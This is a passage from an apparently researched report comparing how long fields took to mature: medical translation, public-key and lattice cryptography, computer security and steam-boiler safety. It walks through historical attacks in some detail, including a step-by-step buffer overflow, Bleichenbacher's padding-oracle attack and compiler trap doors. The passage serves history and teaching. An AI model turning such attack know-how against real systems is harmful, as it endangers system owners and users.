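Suppose 100 discoveries look promising, but only five become useful, each after 20 years, and the other 95 never do. A study that traced the five successes back would correctly find a lag of 20 years. But a prediction, made at the start, that any given one of the 100 would be useful in 20 years would have a 95% chance of being wrong.

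The real numbers in medicine are close to this. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite a count that followed 101 claims published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, each describing a discovery with clear clinical potential. By 2003, according to the passage that Science-Based Medicine quotes, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in extensive use. Some of the others may have succeeded after 2003, and a survival calculation, which a later section explains, can allow for such unfinished cases. Even so, about 95 percent of the discoveries had produced no licensed treatment about two decades after publication, whereas the median lag for famous claims that survived was 17 years.

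Ahmadpoor and Jones also counted forwards from papers and found that 80 percent connected to a patent. This is compatible with the count of licensed treatments because the end events are so different. A paper needs only one chain of citations to connect to a patent, whereas a licensed treatment has to pass clinical trials. The count of licensed treatments is a much better guide to reliable output.

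In a review of clinical trials, Hopewell and colleagues found that trials with positive results took four to five years to be published, while those with negative or null results took six to eight. Anyone who surveys a young field will therefore see its successes before its failures and is likely to be too optimistic about its speed and success rate.

### From one finding to a whole field

Even a perfect measurement of how long findings take to reach practical use would not give L, the lag for a whole field, because a field produces many findings, often in parallel. The first useful output arrives as soon as any one finding reaches practical use, but reliable output needs every finding it depends on, including the slowest. If a field makes ten discoveries in its first year, and they take between 10 and 40 years to reach use, outsiders could have something useful after 10 years but would wait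 40 years for a reliable system that needs all ten.

A field also doesn't make most of its necessary discoveries in its first year. Mansfield's way of counting splits L into the time from the field's founding to the last finding it needs, and the time from that finding to working output. He measured only the second part. If the last finding neural networks needed was the demonstration that graphics chips speed up training, the first part took more than sixty years, counted from the McCulloch–Pitts model, and the second took only a few, up to the ImageNet result.

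The short lags in these studies are therefore compatible with fields that take half a century to mature. Someone who uses Mansfield's seven years as an estimate of L for alignment assumes that researchers already have every finding they need.

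## Cryptography: from public-key encryption to standards that withstand attack

Cryptographic methods have to withstand deliberate attack. Public-key encryption began in the 1970s and now protects most web traffic. Lattice cryptography began in 1996, and governments are now adopting it to replace earlier public-key methods.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange messages in cipher first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, pointed out that large computer networks could not work this way. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a million users would need about 500 billion keys. They proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. With very small numbers, it works like this:

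1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She works out 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23, and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 7. He works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23, and sends Alice the remainder, 17.
4. Alice raises Bob's 17 to the power 6 and divides by 23. The remainder is 12.
5. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 7 and divides by 23. The remainder is again 12.

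Both get 12, the remainder when 5 raised to the power 6 × 7 is divided by 23, and this is now their shared key. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 17. To get the key, she would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. This power is called a discrete logarithm. Here she can try all 22 possibilities. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a prime of 200 binary digits, Alice and Bob would each need at most 400 multiplications per step, while the eavesdropper would need about 10³⁰ operations by the best method they knew. Mathematicians have since found much better methods, and systems of this type now use primes of at least 2,048 binary digits.

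Diffie and Hellman could not prove that their exchange was secure. Anyone who could compute these logarithms quickly could break it, and there might also be other ways to break it. They also described a more powerful tool, the public-key cryptosystem, in which each person publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another for decrypting. They had no practical example of one. An early reviewer, whom *Some Quotes* identifies as J.S. Joel, wrote that he "was unconvinced". In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman supplied a practical example, now called RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who could factor the product could work out the private key.

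The British intelligence agency GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis showed in a secret report of January 1970 that encryption without a shared key was possible. As Schneier recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found something very close to the Diffie–Hellman exchange in 1974. Like the public version, Williamson's method is secure only if nobody finds a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem. He acknowledged this in his paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, but wrote that "any method of encryption must depend upon something of this sort".

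GCHQ disclosed this work only in 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US defence profile. The lags below start in 1976 because, before then, only people with access to the classified work could attack the idea or build on it. Starting in 1970 would add six years.

### What a security proof establishes

Mathematical arguments for the strength of ciphers had a poor record. Diffie and Hellman write that inventors in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries usually cited the enormous number of possible keys as evidence that a cipher was strong, and then somebody broke it anyway. Cryptographers came to trust a system only after skilled people had tried hard to break it and failed. Diffie and Hellman hoped that the new mathematical theory of computation would make proofs of security credible again.

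A proof of security needs a definition of security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied in 1982. They required that a ciphertext reveal nothing useful about the message, even partially. Suppose Alice encrypts either "yes" or "no" with Bob's public key, using a method that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can encrypt both words herself and see which one matches, without ever finding the private key. To meet the definition, public-key encryption therefore has to include some randomness, which the original form of RSA lacked.

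Cryptographers usually state the definition of security as a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. A blind guess is right half the time. The system is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can guess correctly noticeably more often than that.

To prove that a system meets this definition, cryptographers use a reduction. They assume that some attacker can win the game, then show how to use that attacker to solve a well-known hard problem, such as factoring. If the problem really is hard, no such attacker exists.

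The conclusion depends on the assumption that factoring is hard. Nobody has proved this, and people believe it because good mathematicians have failed to find a fast method. A reduction can also be too inefficient to be useful. If it converts a one-day attack into a factoring program that runs for a trillion years, the attack could exist even if factoring is hard. Real attackers may have options that the game doesn't allow, the proof may contain a mistake, and a programmer may introduce a bug when turning the mathematics into software.

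### Deployed systems that failed

An early public-key system failed because it was based on a hard problem but used cases of it that turned out to be easy. The knapsack problem is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Diffie and Hellman had suggested it as a basis for cryptography, but they warned that theory showed only that the worst cases were probably difficult, and a cipher needs typical cases to be difficult. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for example, the problem is trivial. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a system that started from an easy list of this kind and disguised it as a hard one, in a way that only the owner knew how to undo. In 1982 Shamir found a fast way to get around the disguise, so an attacker did not have to solve the general problem.

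RSA itself survived, but some systems built on it did not. In 1995 the browser company Netscape released SSL, a protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and millions of people were soon relying on public-key encryption to shop online. SSL used a standard format for RSA messages, in which the hidden text had to begin with two particular values. Many servers returned an error when a message did not fit this format. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use this error to read a recorded message. RSA lets anyone multiply a hidden message by a number of their choice without being able to read it. The attacker sends the server about a million copies altered in this way, and each one that doesn't cause the error narrows the range in which the original must lie, until the attacker can identify it.

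Several years before Bleichenbacher's attack, theorists had defined security against attackers who can submit their own ciphertexts, but many engineers had considered such attackers unrealistic. Even after the attack, the standard's maintainers kept the old format and told programmers to hide the error. Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found in 2017 that the attack, which they renamed ROBOT, still worked against 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook's, although it had been published 19 years earlier and a remedy was known.

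Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a better format, in 1994 with what looked like a proof that it resisted such attackers. It entered a major RSA standard in 1998. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof had a gap and that no argument of the same kind could fill it. Other cryptographers soon produced a different proof that works for RSA in particular, although its reduction is less efficient. Nobody had to withdraw OAEP, but experts had relied on a flawed proof of its security for seven years.

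Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys, was a worse failure because somebody probably intended it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard in 2006. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever had chosen its two fixed constants could know a secret relation between them, and could then predict the generator's future output after seeing a little of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, had supplied the constants. NIST did not advise people to stop using Dual EC until 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. Diffie and Hellman had warned in 1976 that a cipher accepted "from a possible opponent" might contain hidden trap doors.

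By the 2010s, researchers had found a long series of attacks on TLS, the successor to SSL, most of them after companies had deployed it. For TLS 1.3, published in 2018, the designers invited researchers to attack the drafts and write security proofs for them before release. They also removed the way of using RSA that Bleichenbacher had exploited.

### Lattice cryptography

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very fast, could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms. Such a machine would break both RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange. None exists yet, but Shor's result gave cryptographers a reason to want systems based on a different hard problem.

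In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a promising source of hard problems for cryptography in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He proved that anyone who could solve random examples of a certain lattice problem could also solve the worst cases of related problems. Diffie and Hellman had said that knapsacks lacked this guarantee.

In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a more convenient problem, called learning with errors. The attacker receives many equations in the same unknowns, each slightly wrong, and has to find the unknowns. Suppose they are x = 3 and y = 5, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The value of 2x + 7y is 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, but the published equation gives 8 because it includes an error of 1. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 combinations. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many to try. The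 school method of combining equations to eliminate unknowns also fails, because it combines the errors too, until they hide the answer. Regev showed that a fast method for solving typical examples would give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of well-studied lattice problems.

Systems built directly on Regev's problem need large keys. Later designers made the keys smaller by adding algebraic structure to the lattices, but attackers can try to exploit that structure.

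In 2016 NIST opened a public competition for encryption that would resist quantum computers. Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026) describes an eight-year process that began with 82 algorithms from groups in 25 countries, which cryptographers around the world then tried to break. In July 2022 NIST chose a lattice system, Kyber, as its main method for agreeing on keys. It kept several others under study as possible additions, including SIKE, which used different mathematics and had unusually small keys.

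Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a way to break SIKE. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Their attack used a theorem from 1997. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011, and specialists had examined the system for over a decade without noticing that the theorem applied to it.

NIST published Kyber as a standard, FIPS 203, in August 2024, under the name ML-KEM. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (Alagic, Dang and colleagues, 2024) describes it only as "believed to be secure", and no one could honestly claim more. The worst-case proofs are too loose to show how large ML-KEM's keys must be, so the designers set the sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

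### Standards and migration in late 2026

A new attack tested that belief on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and the related signature standard ML-DSA. Anthropic found the algorithm with unreleased versions of its Claude models. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a new review group of independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the group's minimum estimate for the number of quantum operations is a 302-digit figure.

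The attack still matters, because the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as the keys get larger. In a made-up example, a method that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × n² steps eventually beats one that takes 2ⁿ steps, but only once n reaches 350, when both would take impossibly long. The danger is that somebody will shrink the 10¹⁰⁰. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will extend to the key sizes in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes a dismissive reaction in its title, but also reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The structure that allows smaller keys may also make them less secure.

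CIRG nevertheless advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM, and in May 2026 it advanced nine more signature methods to a third round of study, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

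Replacing the old methods will take much longer than choosing new ones. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's estimate that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from standard to full integration. At that pace, counting from FIPS 203, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044. The move from Triple DES, an older cipher for data, to its successor, AES, seems to have taken longer. The security vendor Qryptonic (2025), citing a NIST white paper, puts it at 23 years.

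The US government wants to be at the early end of that range. NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035, and the most sensitive federal systems must switch to new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030. The switch is urgent even before a quantum computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once one does. In December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). But an October report by government auditors found that agencies had not prepared adequately and, for instance, had not identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*.

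### Definitions, attacks and competitions

Public attack probably did the most to make cryptography trustworthy. RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange still have no proof that the problems they rely on are hard. People trust them because thousands of capable researchers have had decades and strong incentives to break them, and the best results so far have only forced users to choose longer keys. Public attack also removed bad ideas with fairly little harm. Researchers broke Merkle and Hellman's knapsack system after four years, and they broke SIKE while NIST was still considering it as a standard.

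Precise definitions made those attacks more useful. Diffie and Hellman remarked that a solution can appear to work more easily in cryptography than in any other field, because almost any scrambling produces text that looks meaningless. Once researchers had agreed on a game that defined security, a critic could show that a system was insecure by winning it, and nobody could dispute that the attack counted. Designers could also use the definitions to find what they had overlooked. The definition that covers Bleichenbacher's attack predated it, and engineers could have avoided the problem by taking that definition seriously.

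Checking an attack can still be slow. According to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, Claude took about a week in 2026 to develop an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. In the same month, an attack found with Claude's help led the designers of HAWK, a candidate signature method, to withdraw it from NIST's process.

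NIST's competitions added a common target and a deadline. NIST first used this format between 1997 and 2000 to choose AES as the replacement for DES, the earlier US standard. Many people had long been suspicious of DES because the NSA had secretly influenced its design. For AES, anybody could submit a cipher or attack the 15 accepted candidates, and two Belgians designed the winner. Rival teams had good reason to look for faults in each other's ciphers, and an official committee might not have had the same incentive.

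Public attack improves a standard only if somebody acts on the results. Shumow and Ferguson showed the flaw in Dual EC to an expert audience a year after NIST had standardised it, but NIST took six more years to advise against using it. Surviving several years of public attack is also weaker evidence of security than it seems, especially when few people understand the mathematics well enough to attack the scheme. SIKE had passed through three rounds of a well-run competition before it was broken.

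### How long each case took

Each lag below starts from the first key result that other researchers could read. For public-key encryption this is Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, and for lattice-based cryptography it is Ajtai's 1996 paper.

| End point | Public-key encryption | Lattice cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| First useful output | 1989, RSA in the office program Lotus Notes (13 years) | 2022, a lattice method on by default in the remote-login program OpenSSH (26 years) |
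| Reliable output | 2018, TLS 1.3 (42 years) | 2024, FIPS 203, provisionally (28 years) |
| Routine adoption | 2017, encryption of over half the pages that Firefox users loaded (41 years) | Not reached by December 2026 (at least 30 years) |

The dates for reliable output are the most debatable. Someone who cares only about RSA encryption, rather than the whole protocol around it, could choose 2001, when cryptographers repaired the proof for OAEP, and get a lag of 25 years. The later date suits this report better because, before TLS 1.3, attackers kept finding ways around sound mathematics. With that date, routine adoption came slightly before reliability. For lattices, 2024 is provisional because ML-KEM is meant to resist large quantum computers, and nobody can yet attack it with one. Some firms used an older lattice system, NTRU, before 2022, and counting them would shorten the lag to first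 useful output.

On these dates, lattice cryptography became reliable 14 years faster than public-key encryption, but three years slower if the 2001 date is used. Earlier work helped most clearly after 2016. The designers of Kyber already had a security definition that covered attackers like Bleichenbacher's, a general method for meeting it, a competition format that had worked for AES, and TLS, where the result could be deployed. Kyber became a standard eight years after NIST's call. Before 2016, lattice researchers had many of the same definitions and still took two decades, partly because the existing systems worked and few people wanted a replacement. The inherited methods therefore seem to have shortened the last stage much more than the search for a sound foundation, although growing fear of quantum computers could account for some of the speed.

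Lattice cryptography was a new branch of an established field, and its founders did not have to work out what "secure" should mean. The 25 to 42 years that public-key encryption took to mature are more relevant to a field that still has to settle its own definitions.

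## Computer security: known remedies and insecure systems

Bleichenbacher's attack still worked on major websites 19 years after cryptographers knew how to stop it, and computer security has many similar delays. Some of the field's best remedies date from the early 1970s, yet most computers still run without them. Its history therefore shows two separate lags, the time until somebody knows how to build a secure system and the time until most people use one.

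### The Ware report

In the 1960s computers became able to serve many users at once, so one user's program could read or alter another's data. In 1967 the US Department of Defense set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to find out whether a shared machine could safely hold secrets. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), known as the Ware report, concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, whose users all had security clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines. The task force thought designers of secure systems were "still on the steep part of the learning curve".

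The Ware report also recommended many specific precautions. Schulze and Silomon, in *Revisiting Past Cyber Security Recommendations*, list some that are still familiar, such as checking who each user is, giving users different permissions and logging every transaction. They cite a 2023 finding by US security agencies that government networks often kept insecure default settings and failed to separate ordinary users' privileges from administrators'.

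Few people could read the report at first. It was classified because readers might mistake it for official policy, although by its own admission it contained nothing a good technical library lacked. Ware (2000), in *Historical Document Up on RAND Site*, recalled that it stayed classified for nine years, but Schulze and Silomon say it was declassified in 1975.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force next asked a panel of experts what research it should pay for. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's plan, which anyone could read. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had every right to use the machine and could write programs for it. Its defence was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might try to use:

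1. Each user or running program is a subject, and each file, device or program that a subject might use is an object.
2. A table has a row for every subject and a column for every object. Each cell lists what that subject may do with that object, such as read it or write to it.
3. Whenever a program tries to use an object, the monitor looks up the cell.
4. If the cell allows the action, the program goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor refuses.

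Suppose Alice may read the payroll file but not change it. Her text editor runs on her behalf, so it has the same permissions. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the editor that would raise his own salary, the monitor will block it.

The monitor protects the system only if nobody can tamper with it, no program can get around it, and it is small enough for people to check completely. The software part of the monitor is called the security kernel. Everything outside the kernel can contain mistakes, or even hostile code, without breaking the rules in the table.

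The panel found that no commercial system met these standards. A Honeywell operating system (the program that runs a computer and shares it among users) suspended its memory checks while it did certain jobs for users. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. Attackers hired to test it had repeatedly broken in.

Anderson estimated that breaking into a typical system would cost less than 3,000 dollars. After one successful break-in, programmers spent 10 to 15 person-years making over 250 repairs to a large system. He thought an attacker could still find a new flaw in a repaired system within three months, for about 8,000 dollars in all. The panel therefore considered it futile to patch known faults in a bad design. It proposed spending 8 million dollars over six years on a secure prototype, far less than the roughly 100 million dollars a year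 it estimated that insecure computers were costing the Air Force, largely through duplicate machines and inefficient working.

### Buffer overflows

The panel also described an early relative of what became one of the commonest attacks, the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for some data, such as a name. The attack usually works like this:

1. A program reserves space for eight characters. Close by, it keeps a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current task ends.
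2. The attacker types in a hundred characters instead of eight.
3. The program copies all of them without checking the length. The surplus runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the return address.
4. The attacker has chosen the characters so that the new address points back into the typed text, which contains instructions.
5. When the task ends, the processor jumps to that address and runs the attacker's instructions with all the program's powers.

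The panel had found the flaw in a system then in use. One of the system's services moved data between a user's memory and the operating system's without properly checking the addresses, so a user could write new code into the operating system and take over the machine. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, used a buffer overflow to spread across the early internet.

### Multics

By then Multics had avoided the problem for years. MIT and its industrial partners began designing this large shared computer system in 1965, with security among their original goals. Karger and Schell reviewed its published security problems in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) and found essentially no buffer overflows.

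They give two reasons. The first is the programming language, PL/I, in which a programmer has to state the maximum length of any piece of text, and the program cuts off anything longer. In C, the language of most later operating systems, a text continues until a special marker, and programmers have to remember to check its length themselves. The second reason is the hardware. Multics could prevent data from being run as instructions, which blocks step 5. It also stopped programs from running off the end of one block of memory into another, and it arranged memory so that an overflow hit unused space instead of the return address. Overflows were still possible, but a programmer had to work hard to create one.

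Multics was still not secure. When the Air Force offered to pay for improvements, Honeywell, which sold the system, at first declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then Air Force officers, set out to show that it wasn't. Their combined effort took less than half of one person's time, and they found weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, which they published in 1974. One weakness arose when engineers modified the processor and accidentally created a sequence of instructions that skipped the access check.

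They also planted a trap door, a hidden way in, in the copy of Multics that programmers used for development at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the evaluation came out, even though the evaluation hinted at it. A trap door that does nothing until it receives a secret password will pass almost any test. Reading the source code may not reveal it either, because a corrupted compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can add the trap door as it translates. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in a 1984 lecture.

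Karger and Schell nevertheless judged Multics much better than its rivals. They considered it good enough for a building where everyone had at least a Secret clearance, and thought it could be made safe for open use if programmers rebuilt it around a security kernel. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE began that work. The Air Force ordered the work stopped in August 1976, although Karger and Schell write that it was going well, cost little by military standards and had wide support. Schell was not neutral, since he had managed the Air Force study that recommended security kernels, but later kernels showed that the idea was practical.

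### From the Orange Book to seL4

In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for grading the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1. Grade B2 required a well-structured design and access rules that users could not override, so that the owner of a Top Secret file could not pass it to someone with only a Secret clearance. A1 also required a mathematical argument that the design obeyed a precise security policy.

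An improved Multics earned a B2 rating in 1985. Another Honeywell system, SCOMP, had reached A1 the year before, but few others followed. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a kernel for its popular VAX computers that was meant to reach A1, then cancelled it in 1990, partly because hardly any customers had committed to buying it. Karger and Schell report two complaints that could both have been valid: vendors said the market would not pay for high security, and customers said nobody had offered them a mainstream product that had it.

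The way vendors sold security also mattered. Every Multics customer received the new protections, so application developers had to make their software work with them. Other vendors sold similar protections as options, and many application developers did not know they existed. The Orange Book soon looked dated. In the discussion below CERIAS's *Rethinking computing insanity, practice and research* (2008), the security researcher Eugene Spafford criticised the Orange Book for assuming one large operating system and no networks.

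An A1 proof covered only the design, so programmers could still make mistakes in the code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia closed most of that gap with seL4, a small kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof rules out buffer overflows and many other errors in that code. Designing and writing the kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which roughly 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and methods.

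Linux has more than 30 million lines. At 20 person-years per 8,700 lines, a similar proof for all of it would take nearly 70,000 person-years, and the true figure would be higher because larger programs take more work per line. It makes more sense to use seL4 as the kind of small trusted core that Anderson's panel had in mind, which limits the damage the rest of the system can do. Peisert (2022), in *Unsafe at Any Clock Speed*, mentions an autonomous helicopter with formally verified software that survived hacking contests.

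A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secrets through side effects of techniques ordinary processors use to run faster. The specification did not cover such effects, so proving that the code met it could not have prevented the attacks.

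### Memory-safe languages

A remedy that takes less work is to write programs in a memory-safe language, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. Java and several other languages have done this for decades, but they give programmers too little control over the machine to suit most operating systems. Peisert discusses computer scientist Paul van Oorschot's suggestion that the lack of a memory-safe language with enough control prolonged the use of C. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, largely filled this gap by doing most of the checks before the program runs. People therefore learned how to apply this remedy well long after the problem appeared.

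The best evidence that it works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google reported that memory-safety flaws, which include buffer overflows, fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The usual share in the industry is about 70 percent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts Android's 2025 share below 20 percent. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

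Google achieved this while leaving most of the old code in place. Flaws are concentrated in new code, because people find and fix them as the code ages. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Writing only new code in a safe language therefore removes the largest source of flaws first.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has over a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The figure is uncertain because it depends on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. But even with nine more undiscovered flaws, the ratio would still be about 500. These are all Google's own figures, and the company has an interest in good news about Android, though the published vulnerability reports limit how far it could exaggerate.

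### Why the problem persisted

Security economists blame insecure systems on incentives. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson of Cambridge argued that software markets reward the firm that gets big first, so firms release early and fix security later. The people who could prevent an attack also often don't bear the losses from it. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, so banks grew careless and fraud rose sharply. Butler Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), put more of the responsibility on buyers, who expect little harm from attacks and prefer new features to security that gets in their way.

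Android's experience with Rust supports the view that effort and expense affect whether remedies are adopted. Google's engineers spend about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they have to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Adoption grew once Rust was more convenient as well as safer. But effort and expense cannot explain everything, because changing a default password takes nearly none of either and many organisations still don't do it. Peisert mostly blames profit and expediency, but admits that the low adoption of the available remedies remains "something of a mystery".

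Complexity made the remedies harder to apply. In 1973 the core of Multics was about 628 kilobytes, which people then considered very large. Karger and Schell found that SELinux, a security addition to Linux, was more than two and a half times as big with its example policy, not counting Linux itself. CERIAS's essay argues that using one general-purpose system for every job creates much of this complexity, and that funders have preferred quick repairs to research on replacements.

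When mainstream systems began to forbid running data as instructions in the 2000s, attackers adapted by chaining together fragments of code already in memory. Karger and Schell had called the ban on running data the most important of the three hardware protections in Multics, so Multics would probably have resisted modern attackers less well than its record suggests.

Part of the problem was a lack of good science. Anderson's panel complained that no test could establish when a system had become secure, and this is still true of most systems. The lack of a test also makes the incentives worse, because buyers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one won't pay extra for security, and a firm that spends money on it will lose to one that only claims to. Incentives are probably the main reason people left cheap, proven remedies unused. The lack of good science explains why the strongest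 remedies were so expensive and covered so little.

The pessimists tend to understate how much security has improved. Anderson's typical break-in cost less than 3,000 dollars in 1972. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought undisclosed flaws, offered up to 2 million dollars for a way to take over an iPhone remotely without its owner doing anything. The iPhone is one of the best-protected consumer products, so the comparison exaggerates the typical gain, but the gain is real even after inflation. Over the same period, computers spread from a few guarded rooms to billions of people, and the number of attackers and the value of what they could steal grew too. Karger and Schell predicted in 2002 that within thirty years there would be either horrific disasters or products with effective security. By 2026 there had been some serious attacks and some products with effective security. Attacks had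 disrupted British hospitals, a shipping company's ports and an American fuel pipeline, but society still got most of the value of computers.

AI is making flaws easier to find and repair. In 2026 Claude helped find attacks on cryptographic schemes, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own code first. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and installation is often the slow part. AI could also find old flaws that people had missed, which would make old code less safe than Google's estimates imply. It would shorten the lag most if it made the strong remedies easier to apply, for instance by translating C into Rust or writing proofs like seL4's.

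### The dates

The lags below start in 1972, when Anderson's panel published the first key result that other researchers could read.

| End point | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First useful output | Multics, with its added protections, earns a B2 (1985) | 13 years |
| Reliable output, one component | seL4 (2009) | 37 years |
| Reliable output, whole systems in common use | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 54 years |
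| Routine adoption | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 54 years |

Starting from the Ware report would add two years. The 13-year figure is probably too high, since the Pentagon was using Multics well before evaluators graded it. The 37-year figure is more debatable. It would fall to 12 years if an A1 evaluation, which SCOMP received in 1984, counted as sufficient proof. It would rise if the proof had to cover the processor, which seL4's does not.

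Computer security has reached reliable output for a single component, but not for the systems people use. For those systems it is a censored case, meaning it had not reached the end event when last observed, so we know only that the lag is at least 54 years. Recording the lag as exactly 54 years, or leaving the case out for lack of an end date, would make fields appear to mature faster than they do.

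## Safety engineering: reliability learned from accidents

Safety engineering is the work of keeping machines from killing people by accident. Safety engineers rarely face deliberate attackers, and they can measure progress better than computer security researchers can, because accidents leave wreckage and deaths that can be counted. Steam boilers have one of the longest records. More than a century passed between the first high-pressure engines and a national code for building boilers safely.

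### Steam boilers

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. From about 1800, Richard Trevithick and others used pressures above 30 pounds, which saved coal but put far more strain on the metal. In September 1803 a high-pressure boiler exploded at Greenwich. The boy who knew how to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve, according to the historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005).

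Bartrip counts 2 recorded boiler explosions and 3 deaths in Britain in 1800–09, 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Record-keeping improved and boilers became more common, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Attendants put bricks on safety valves to get more pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

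Engineers also had wrong ideas about why boilers burst. Some thought that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. In 1830, after an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed perhaps 60 people at Memphis, the US Treasury paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators built a small glass boiler so that they could see inside, and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that a slow rise in pressure was as deadly as a sudden one. They also found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although a reputable engineer had claimed that it would cause an explosion. The experiments revealed a fault in a French safety device, an alloy meant to melt when the boiler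 got too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, so the investigators enclosed it in a tube.

The institute reported in 1836 and 1837, but few of the people who ran steamboats learned of its results. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) says that the separate edition ran to only 500 copies and that confusion about the causes of explosions continued. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted the old one at length.

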